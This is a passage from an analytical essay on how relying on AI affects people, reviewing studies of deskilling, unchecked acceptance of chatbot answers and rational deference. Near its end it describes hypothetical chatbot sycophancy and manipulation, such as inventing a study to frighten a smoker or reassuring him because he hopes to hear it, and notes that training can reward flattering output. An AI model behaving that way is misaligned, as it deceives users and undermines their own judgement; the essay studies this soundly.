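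The breadth of AI's superiority also matters. Someone who lets a program choose all his Go moves still has to think about his work, his money and his marriage. If AI met Bostrom's definition, asking it would be the best way to get a good result in almost all of these areas, and people would think for themselves only where they enjoyed it or where the rules required it, as in a Go tournament.

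## Loss of skill through reliance on AI

The argument's second premise is that people who rely on AI for mental work in general lose skill. Ashe had a similar view about Go. The students in Ashe's league who copied moves from a second monitor believed they were still learning the game, but Ashe thought they were fooling themselves.

Cognitive offloading is often harmless. It becomes a problem when it leads to deskilling, but people use that word for several different things:

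- A skill fades. Someone could once do the task well, stopped practising, and now does it worse. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only in this sense.
- A skill never forms. A beginner lets the tool do the exercises and doesn't learn what they were meant to teach.
- Effort drops. The person still has the ability but no longer bothers to use it.
- Results dip just after the tool goes away. The person may be out of rhythm for a few minutes, or may simply be back at their old level.

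A dip is the easiest of these to measure and the least worrying. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) mentions a study in which consultants with no technical training could do data science with AI's help but lost that ability when the AI was taken away. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. Taking off an exoskeleton leaves people no weaker than before they put it on, unless their muscles wasted while they wore it. To detect a similar loss of skill, researchers have to compare people who have lost the tool with people who never had it, and then test both groups again much later. Most studies make the comparison but skip the later test.

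### How offloading could weaken a skill

People get better at a task by attempting it, making mistakes and correcting them. Practice tests and homework exercises teach much more than the same time spent on other kinds of study, according to research cited in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026). A learner who gets the answer from a chatbot doesn't attempt the task, and so has no mistakes to correct.

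Relying on AI may also make people less willing to put in effort. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest that people who get answers within seconds come to expect that speed, so working alone feels harder than it used to and they hand even more work to AI. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem never find out what they can manage. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing their results, and the experiments did not test them directly.

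If this account is right, offloading should do little damage to people's skills when they keep practising in some other way, or when the tool takes over a part of the job they learned nothing from. For example, novelists don't get worse at writing novels when they stop typing out clean copies of their drafts.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked on fraction problems. One group worked on 12 problems with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, available in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave the group 3 more problems to solve alone. The comparison group worked on all 15 without help. Participants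 in both groups could skip problems, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

On the last 3 problems, the AI group solved 57% and the comparison group solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more of them.

This gap is probably too large, for a reason Liu and colleagues point out. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, because they wanted to study people who could do basic fractions. Someone who could not do fractions would be excluded when working alone but could stay in the study by copying from the chatbot. This rule and a simple attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The comparison group therefore lost many of its weakest members, while the AI group kept its own.

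The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone first took a pretest of 3 easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude, removing about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the comparison group. The comparison group also had a sidebar with worked solutions to the pretest, which disappeared when the AI group lost the chatbot, so that both groups lost something from the screen. After 11 problems with or without the chatbot, everyone solved 3 alone. The third experiment used the same design for reading comprehension, with 201 people, 5 practice questions and 3 test questions like those in American college admission tests.

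| Experiment by Liu and colleagues | Solved alone, AI group | Solved alone, comparison group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, better-controlled version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

With the better controls, the gap on fraction problems shrank from 17 points to 6. Over 3 problems, a 6-point gap is about one extra failure for every five or six people. The difference in skipping was small enough to be chance, but because skipped problems counted as wrong, it could account for about half of the 6 points. The reading experiment showed a larger gap and a clearer rise in skipping, but it had far fewer people and screened them with a single pretest question.

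In the second experiment, the harm was concentrated among people who asked the chatbot for answers. The 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly used it to get answers directly solved 65% of the test problems. Those who used it for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group.

People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, and the kind of person who asks for a hint may also try harder afterwards, so these results don't establish that asking for hints is safe and asking for answers is harmful. Another 12% of the AI group said they had not used the chatbot at all. They had worked unaided, like the comparison group, yet they solved 89%, which was 12 points more. Since the chatbot can hardly have taught them anything, the difference must come from chance or from the sort of people they were. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but 3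 easy questions measure ability only roughly, and diligence even less well.

The difference in results more likely came from practice than from forgetting, since none of these people can have forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour. The comparison group had just practised on 11 problems, seeing the right answer after each mistake, while most of the AI group had not. Some of the AI group may also have tried less hard because they resented doing the work themselves after a machine had done it for them, particularly as they had nothing to gain from a correct answer. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days. The news agency AFP nevertheless told readers, in the South China Morning Post's *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026), that AI diminished people's results "in the long run".

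### Learning something new with AI

There is better evidence that relying on AI can keep people from learning a skill in the first place. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a guarded version, which teachers had helped to prepare and which gave hints instead of answers. The rest had only their usual materials, such as the textbook.

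KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but then scored 17% worse on a test they took without the chatbot. Students with the guarded tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did no better or worse on the test.

The guarded tutor is encouraging because it removed nearly all of the harm while leaving a powerful model in students' hands. It also shows how little practice scores reveal when AI is around. A teacher who saw only the practice sessions would have thought that both chatbots were a triumph, and the students could not have corrected her. According to Strömberg and colleagues, those who did worse did not notice that they had learned less. (Purpose-built tutors have produced real learning gains in some other trials.)

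Shen and Tamkin found something similar among working programmers. They asked 52 people who used the programming language Python at least weekly to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored about 4 points lower on average. They also did not finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

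Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience, so knowing how to program evidently did not protect people from failing to learn a new part of programming.

Quiz scores varied widely among people who used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors scored 65%. Two who generated the code first and then questioned the assistant until they understood it scored 86%. Four who kept asking it to find and fix their bugs scored 24% and were also the slowest. With groups this small, one unusually strong or careless participant could change the ranking, and people had again chosen their own approach.

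*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a later experiment with logic puzzles, fits the same pattern. People used a simulated AI assistant more when they had to give up less to ask it, and those who asked for help did worse once it was removed. Their progress was more closely related to how much reasoning they did themselves than to how often they asked. This is also only an association, but it has now appeared in studies of fractions, code and puzzles.

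### Thirty months in Chinese schools

The longest study of the question comes from a county in central China with more than a million inhabitants. Strömberg and colleagues obtained 30 months of homework and exam results for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, and a survey in June 2025 asked the students when they had first used generative AI. The researchers compared the change in students' results after they started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never used it. This method works if the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel without AI. Before anyone started using it, the scores were almost identical and moved in parallel.

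Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their average time on an assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The full effect on entrance exams, which cover several years of material, appeared only after about two years, when scores were 24% lower for high school entrance and 18% lower for college entrance. Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week scored about 5% lower in the monthly exams, and those who reported five hours or more scored 30% lower.

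About four-fifths of established users finished their homework faster than the quickest students who did not use AI, so they were almost certainly using AI to do it for them. The rest spent as long on homework as students without AI, and they did about as well in exams.

These effects are enormous, and there are reasons to doubt their size. The average student saved only 5–6% of weekly study time, which seems too little to explain a 20% fall in exam scores. Strömberg and colleagues answer that homework is unusually valuable study, and that students who outsource it probably outsource other schoolwork too. A student might also start using AI because he has lost interest in school, in which case his marks would have fallen anyway. They reply that hardly any students who didn't use AI had such a large fall for any reason.

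The starting dates are a more serious problem because they come from students' memories. One group said it had started in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The estimated losses are also largest in early 2023, at about 25%, and shrink to 16% by June 2025, even though AI got much better at homework over that period. Strömberg and colleagues think students or teachers adapted, but mistaken dates could also have distorted the early figures. The two-year results depend on students who said they had started by June 2023, before the launch of Doubao, which later became one of their most popular tools. The general direction is easy to believe and agrees with the Turkish trial, but the exact figures are much less reliable, especially after two years.

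Even at face value, the study shows that teenagers failed to learn what they were taught at school, not that anyone lost an ability they once had. Failing to learn a skill may well be worse than losing one, since an adult who has let a skill fade still has something to revive.

### Doctors and pilots

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI makes an existing skill fade. It studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI to help detect adenomas, then used it in some examinations but not others. Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients examined without AI.

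That is a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be small or large. This study attracts much more attention than one about fractions because a missed adenoma can become a fatal cancer.

However, the study compared two periods rather than randomised groups of doctors with and without experience of AI, so other things may have changed in between. Margondai and colleagues list critics' published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, only nineteen doctors took part, and the study did not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though one would expect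 both to fall if the doctors had become less skilled.

The Hospitalist reports that the fall was larger at centres with higher initial detection rates, which surprised the researchers because they had expected experienced doctors to be less affected. Chance could produce this pattern without any deskilling, because a centre with an unusually good rate in one period will tend to have a more ordinary one in the next.

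If AI did cause the fall, the doctors might have lost some of their skill at spotting adenomas, or they might have looked less carefully because they were used to a program alerting them. The harm to a patient with a missed adenoma would be the same, but the remedies differ. A doctor who has become less attentive might recover as soon as she knows about the problem, while one who has lost skill would need to practise.

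Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Margondai and colleagues describe research from 2014 which found that pilots' manual skills stayed largely intact, but that their minds wandered more and they got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and judging what to do next. Thinking skills seem to fade sooner than manual ones, which is bad news for chatbot users because thinking is what they delegate.

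### Brain recordings and surveys

The best-known study of AI and the brain is by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025). According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months, some with a language model, some with a search engine and some with neither. The researchers used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Activity in different parts of the brain was less closely connected in those who used the language model. After the first session, 83% of them could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written.

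A brain can be expected to do less work while a machine writes the essay, so this result is far from proof that ChatGPT damages the brain, though people have treated it that way. The more relevant evidence comes from a fourth session, in which people swapped conditions. Nine of those who had used the language model now wrote unaided, and their brain activity differed from that in their earlier sessions. The researchers called this cognitive debt. However, nine people are very few, and a published critique has since documented problems with the study's analysis and reporting.

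Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. The more confidence people had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. Gerlich (2025) found that people who used AI tools more did worse on measures of critical thinking, especially the young. Both results are correlations. Heavy use might weaken critical thinking, but people who dislike thinking hard might also use AI more, and Lee's respondents may have checked its output less because the task was easy and the AI was reliable. Lee's survey also measured effort on particular occasions, which relates more to cognitive surrender than to lost ability.

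Some researchers claim more than their data support. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and reported "skill erosion" based on how confident they felt about solving problems and checking answers. But people's confidence can fall while their ability stays the same, particularly when they compare themselves with a very capable machine.

The field also has a problem with quality. Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (June 2026) reported that a researcher had noticed chart bars whose lengths did not match their labels. Malte Elson, a psychologist who then looked into the paper with her, said some basic claims about how the study was done seemed implausible without further information. Studies that confirm a popular fear spread quickly, which is a reason to check them more carefully.

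### How little anyone has measured over years

Researchers have hardly measured lasting loss of skill. Jolakoski and colleagues, who model a long-term decline in human reasoning mathematically, write that they know of no study that followed people for the several years needed to establish one. The Chinese study covers 30 months but concerns learning. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework still remembered less later, but that too concerns knowledge they were meant to be learning at the time.

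*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, reports that AI helped participants immediately, but that they got no better at answering before they saw its help. Their accuracy on new questions just after using AI declined from week to week. The decline could be due to fading skill or boredom, and the study had no group without AI to tell the two apart.

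A control group that avoids AI is difficult to maintain. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. If this many people won't go without AI for an hour when paid to, a trial that asks them to avoid it for five years is unlikely to succeed.

Companies that sell AI have vast records of how people use it, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that these records show people using the abilities they already have and reveal little about whether anyone is acquiring new ones. A record of a lawyer approving a contract looks the same whether or not she understood the contract. Someone would have to test her without the AI to find out.

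Few of the researchers who build AI systems seem to study deskilling. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on the subject. Psychologists and economists may study it, but they publish elsewhere.

### Calculators, notebooks and the stars

Sceptics can point to many past false alarms. Margondai and colleagues report that two reviews, combining 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving skills. Another review, of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, found that technology users had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment, though this may be because healthier people are more likely to use computers. The once-famous finding that people remember less when they expect to be able to look things up with a search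 engine has partly failed to replicate.

The calculator studies are a good reason not to assume that a tool must weaken the skills of the people whose work it does. But a student with a calculator still has to understand the problem and decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can read the problem, choose the method, do the sums and write up the result. The Turkish trial suggests that this difference matters, because the chatbot took over all of the work and the students learned less.

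It may also matter when a person gets the tool, because some skills are needed to learn others. Liu and colleagues grant that fractions may seem like a task for a calculator, but argue that people have to master them before they can learn algebra.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers offered a deeper objection in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address that someone else would remember. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto that memory does for other people, so it is literally part of his mind. If they are right, it is a mistake to test people's abilities by taking away their AI, because doing so removes part of the mind being tested.

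This is a serious challenge to experiments like Liu's, but AI fits the theory badly. On Clark and Chalmers's account, a tool counts as part of the mind only if its owner has it reliably to hand and automatically accepts what it contains. Otto trusts what he reads in his notebook without checking it. Margondai and colleagues point out that language models make confident mistakes, so a sensible user should not accept their output automatically. Such a user consults a model as they would an adviser. Even if a model were perfect, the theory would be less reassuring than it seems, because a chatbot, unlike the notebook Otto wrote himself and keeps in his pocket, belongs to a company that can alter it overnight or stop providing it.

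A ship's navigator who switches to satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill, but his ship arrives more reliably and few passengers would want him to switch back. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which habitual GPS users had worse spatial memory, which also declined more steeply over three years. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) treats that correlation as a loss of about 30%, but a correlation measures only how closely two things vary together, so it can't be used to calculate how much ability anyone lost. If GPS does weaken people's sense of direction, most of them seem willing to accept that in return for not getting lost.

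### Which skills are worth keeping

The example of the navigator shows that the second premise can be true without being alarming. Useful tools make some skills obsolete, so the argument for early control holds only if people lose skills that still matter when the tool is working well.

Some skills matter because people need them to check the tool. A navigator can do without the stars, but he should be able to read a chart and notice when a satellite fix is plainly wrong. Shen and Tamkin's results are worrying here because the largest gap between their groups was in debugging, that is, finding and explaining errors in code. Programmers who learn with AI may therefore be worst at the skill their employers most need once AI writes the code. This argument is limited, though, because where AI is as far ahead as it is in Go, even experts at their best cannot check most of what it does.

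Other skills matter because the tool may fail. How much they matter depends on how often it fails and how bad the consequences would be. Hardly anyone needs to prepare for losing calculators, but a doctor whose detection program goes down during an examination still has to examine the patient. Only some people need to keep such skills. A ship needs one officer who can navigate by the stars, and a country could pay some of its doctors and engineers to practise without AI, much as it keeps a reserve of soldiers.

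No one else can preserve a person's ability to know their own mind for them. A sum has the same answer whoever does it, but the answer to whether to leave a job or forgive a brother depends on who is asking. People often find out what they think by trying to put it into words, and if a machine supplies the words first, they may settle for an opinion that only sounds like theirs. Kosmyna's small and disputed experiment offers a faint hint of this: those who wrote with the language model felt the least ownership of their essays. Researchers have tested people on fractions, computer code, school exams and spotting adenomas, but they have barely begun to test whether relying on AI makes people worse at working out what they believe and want.

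## Accepting AI answers without checking them

The argument's third premise is that people accept AI's answers without checking them, even when they have the skill to check. For example, a lawyer who reads contracts as well as ever may approve an AI system's summary of one without opening the contract. Her client is then no safer than if she had lost that skill.

Shaw and Nave (2026) named the habit of accepting AI answers without checking them "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps reasoning about the whole. A shopper who adds up prices on a calculator has decided what to add, and would notice if a bag of groceries came to $4,000. Someone who surrenders would miss the error because she has stopped thinking about the question.

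Psychologists had already studied something similar, called automation bias. People who work with automated aids sometimes miss a problem because no alarm went off, or act on a false alarm despite evidence that it is false. Shaw and Nave say that automation bias refers to specific errors like these, while surrender is a broader tendency to stop deliberating. Their experiments separate the two less clearly, because they detect surrender by counting how often people follow a wrong answer, which is one of the errors that make up automation bias.

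Surrender also resembles ordinary trust in an expert, because few patients check what their doctor tells them. But Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) points out that an expert knows one field, isn't always available, and shows doubt in ways that prompt people to weigh the advice. A chatbot will answer almost anything at any hour, usually in a confident tone. A patient also has reasons to trust her doctor, such as his training and licence, and these give her grounds to trust him about medicine but not about her mortgage.

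### Experiments with a rigged chatbot

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized a theory that divides thinking into System 1 (quick intuition) and System 2 (slow, effortful reasoning). Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory adds System 3, artificial reasoning outside the brain, which can assist or replace the other two.

They tested the theory with puzzles based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but anyone who checks can see within seconds that this is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

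In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone on seven reworded puzzles of this kind, and another 238 worked on them with ChatGPT available on the same screen. The second group could ask it anything, and it behaved normally unless they asked about the puzzle in front of them. Hidden instructions then made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation.

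People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who could use the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on only about half of the puzzles, but when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

People with the chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% among those working alone. Some of this extra confidence was justified, because half of the chatbot's answers were right and people with access to it solved about 5 percentage points more of the puzzles. But their confidence was 12 points higher, and it was not significantly lower among people who were given more wrong answers.

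The second experiment gave some participants a 30-second limit. Without AI, they solved 33% of the puzzles, while people with unlimited time solved 47%. Time-limited participants who regularly used the chatbot solved 71% when it was right but only 12% when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%. Evidently, many people could catch errors but had not been trying to, which is a different problem from deskilling. Shaw and Nave offered the money and the feedback together, so it is unclear which helped.

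The more people trusted AI, the more likely they were to follow its wrong answers. People who enjoyed effortful thinking or did well on a short reasoning test were less likely to do so. Employers may therefore find that the staff most eager to use AI are the least inclined to question it.

Shaw and Nave registered their hypotheses before running the three experiments, which covered 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its wrong answer 73% of the time, the right answer 20% of the time, and a different wrong answer 7% of the time. Shaw and Nave count the whole 73% as surrender.

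That is too many, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the one people tend to think of themselves. Someone who had already reached "10 cents" before the chatbot gave the same answer would count as surrendering. In the first experiment, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they solved at most 20% of the puzzles, while people working alone solved 46%. If both groups were equally able, people got roughly a quarter of these puzzles wrong because of the chatbot, which is still a lot for puzzles so easy to check.

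In *The false allure of fast lures*, Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020) had already questioned whether such puzzles measure anything beyond what ordinary maths problems measure. If they don't, the experiments may be better evidence of how people use AI for arithmetic than of judgement in general. Shaw and Nave accept that they need to test other kinds of reasoning, and they did not compare the chatbot with a human adviser. People might have followed a confident stranger just as readily, in which case explaining the results would not require a third system of thought.

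### Later experiments, with and without feedback

Other researchers have since found surrender in other tasks. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose a model that got these questions wrong almost every time. In their first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. Across the experiments without payment, access to AI cut correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the experiment that measured confidence, access raised the average from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

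When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they asked the AI less often and did somewhat better, but they still rarely said "I don't know". The pattern was much the same when the AI's advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. They knew little about the films, and AI had probably answered factual questions well for them before, so asking it was reasonable. They also gave fewer right answers than they would have alone, which is harder to excuse because it means that some of them dropped an answer they knew or could have worked out.

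In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust bad advice. In one experiment, 420 psychology students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then either discussed five of them with an AI assistant or just saw its answers. The assistant was right in the first four rounds for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth round, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt about 95% sure of.

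| Share of students who switched to the wrong answer after a conversation | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each round | 67% | 21% |
| Students never learned the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

Students who got feedback learned which assistants to trust. Those who got none followed an assistant that was always wrong at least as readily as one that had been right until then (the 10-point difference could be chance). Jones and colleagues note that feedback outside the laboratory is often late or absent. Someone who takes a chatbot's career advice may wait years for the result, and even then can't tell how much the advice affected it.

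The same experiment also offers evidence that people don't simply accept whatever an AI system tells them. When the assistant stated its answer without an argument, 17% of students switched, compared with 42% after a conversation. If they had been accepting answers automatically, the answer alone should have worked nearly as well. Unlike the people guessing about cartoon turtles, these students were confident beforehand, and they seem to have needed an argument to change their minds. Those who were misled by the argument still used their judgement, though they used it poorly.

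In another experiment, Jones and colleagues compared advice from AI with advice from other participants, who were not experts. People followed the AI's advice 83% of the time. They followed the other participants' advice less often, but still 65% of the time.

There is less evidence from ordinary work. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students describe how they stopped evaluating the code and information AI gave them and then relied on AI even more. One felt ashamed of depending on it instead of their own knowledge. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) attributes a decline in mathematics students' retention to surrender. This explanation is plausible, but the study infers surrender from the pattern of results.

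### How often the AI has to be right

The harm in all these experiments depends on how often the researchers made the AI fail. Suppose that a share *a* of its answers is right. Using the gain of 25 points and the loss of 15 from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the average effect of access on people's accuracy is

25*a* − 15(1 − *a*) = 40*a* − 15 percentage points.

The average gain is zero when *a* is 37.5%. If the AI is right more often than that, people do better on average with it than without it, even though they follow most of its mistakes. At 50%, the rate in the experiment, they gain 5 points, and at 95% they gain 23. Real chatbots solve puzzles this easy far more than 37.5% of the time, so there is no sign of harm in the average here.

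The calculation assumes that a right answer always adds 25 points and a wrong one always subtracts 15, however common each is. That is unlikely to be exactly true, because people who see mostly right answers will probably consult the AI more and question it less, which would increase both the gain from right answers and the loss from wrong ones. In the extreme case, someone who copies every answer is right exactly as often as the AI, and benefits whenever it is more accurate than they are.

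The break-even point also depends on how well people do alone. Shaw and Nave's results imply quite different values for different groups:

| Group in Shaw and Nave's experiments | Solved alone | Solved when AI was right | Solved when AI was wrong | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
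| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The first figure is 36% rather than 37.5% because the unrounded loss was 14.3 points. People with pay and feedback rejected more bad advice than anyone else, yet they needed the most accurate AI to benefit, because they did well without it and so had more correct answers to lose. The last two rows are rough estimates, since each participant in the third experiment solved only one puzzle without AI. Still, the same reasoning suggests that a mediocre system could help a beginner and harm a specialist.

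### What is wrong with surrender if the AI is usually right

The most obvious worry is that people will miss the rare mistakes. In Jones's experiment, the assistant's wrong answers most easily misled the students who had seen it proved right four times in a row. A good record leads people to trust a system, which makes its next error more dangerous.

But rare errors do little damage on average. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the formula gives a gain of 23 points. If people rejected every wrong answer that would have misled them, the gain would be 23.75. Checking would add only 0.75 points, and people would have to spend time on every answer. Checking is worthwhile when it is quick, as with the bat and the ball, or when a single mistake could be disastrous, as with a drug dose.

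Errors become more serious when many people share them. Suppose eleven judges decide cases by majority, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right almost 99% of the time, because six judges are rarely wrong at once. If all eleven instead copy the answer of the same AI system, which is right 95% of the time, each judge becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 95%. Real people's errors aren't independent either, as the popularity of the answer "10 cents" shows, so the loss would usually be smaller. But comparing each judge's accuracy with and without AI would miss the loss, because every judge improves individually.

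Widespread surrender could also leave nobody knowing how accurate the AI is. The break-even calculation needs a value for *a*, which people can get by comparing the system's answers with answers established independently. A small team could do this with a random sample, but the questions would need to have right answers and the team would need people who can still recognise them.

A last objection would apply even to a system that never made mistakes. Someone who adopts an answer without understanding it can't defend it, apply it to a slightly different case or say what would change her mind. It is hard to call such an opinion her own judgement. This hardly matters for the price of the ball, but it matters much more for beliefs she acts on when dealing with other people.

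### Whether it is rational to defer

Philosophers have a strong argument for deferring to a source more reliable than oneself. If an AI system answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 70% correctly, with independent errors, they will disagree on about 320 of 1,000 questions, and the system will be right on about 285 of those. Unless the person can tell which 35 the system got wrong, she lowers her expected accuracy each time she insists on her own view.

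Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the strongest version of this idea AI preemptionism. It holds that the output of a sufficiently reliable system should replace the user's own reasons, not just add to them. He rejects it, partly because AI is opaque and gives few signs when it is failing. He prefers a "total evidence" view, in which users treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence and weigh it with everything else they know. He thinks this also helps people keep their expertise and gives a reason for human oversight.

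The total evidence view is better when the user knows something that the system doesn't. When she knows nothing relevant, weighing all the evidence leads her to accept the AI's answer anyway, so the two views give the same advice. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave says that surrendering makes sense if the AI is right. A user can't know that in advance, though, so she needs evidence that the AI is reliable on that kind of question. Shaw describes how people lose sight of this when they get good results from AI on code, come to trust it, and start asking it about mental health, where its accuracy may be different.

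A patient can't check a diagnosis herself, so if trials have shown that an AI system diagnoses her condition more accurately than doctors do, she has good reason to believe it. She should still mention any allergy that the system hasn't been given in her records or history. But whether an extra year of life is worth severe side effects depends on what she cares about, and the system's accuracy at diagnosis is no guide to that.

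Accepting an AI's answer without checking it is easiest to justify for a tax question. The law usually determines the answer, the taxpayer can ask for the rule and look it up, and most mistakes cost money he can afford to lose. If a chatbot gave thousands of people the same bad advice, the tax office would probably notice the pattern.

Voting is a harder case because one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter has little reason to check a chatbot's recommendation. But if millions of people follow the same chatbot, its mistakes could decide the result. An election is also supposed to combine many people's judgements, as the panel of eleven judges does, and a voter who copies a recommendation adds no judgement of her own. She can still reasonably ask a chatbot what the candidates have promised, because that is a factual question and she can check the answer.

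The argument for deference is weakest for a moral choice, such as whether a woman should move her father, who has dementia, into a care home against his wishes. She can reasonably rely on AI for facts about his illness or the cost of care. But the case for deferring rests on reliability, and no one can measure a system's reliability on the choice itself because there is no agreed list of right answers. People sometimes defer to a wise friend on such matters, which can be sensible when they know that anger or exhaustion is clouding their judgement. Yet she will have to explain the decision to her father, and "the chatbot recommended it" is not a reason he could accept or dispute. She has not surrendered her judgement if she asks the chatbot for its reasons, thinks them over and finds them convincing, and she can then give them to her father as her own.

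## How AI can steer beliefs, values and choices

The argument's fourth premise is that AI can steer people's beliefs and values. Suppose a woman thinks over a chatbot's reasons before moving her father into a care home. She keeps her own judgement only if those reasons are honest. If the chatbot made them up, or chose them because she seemed to want permission, she could weigh them carefully and still reach a decision that isn't really hers.

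Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he needs to stop smoking. If it gives him accurate figures on lung cancer and he decides to quit, it has persuaded him. If it invents a study to frighten him, it has manipulated him, even though quitting is good for him. If it tells him that ten cigarettes a day are nothing to worry about because he clearly hopes to hear that, it is being sycophantic. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject.

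True statements can blur the line between persuasion and manipulation. A chatbot could tell a man about smokers who lived to 100 and leave out those who died younger. He could examine the argument, but he wouldn't have the facts he needs to reject it.

An AI can steer people without having goals of its own. Developers train models by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, so if flattering or one-sided outputs score well, the model will produce more of them.

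### What makes a chatbot persuasive

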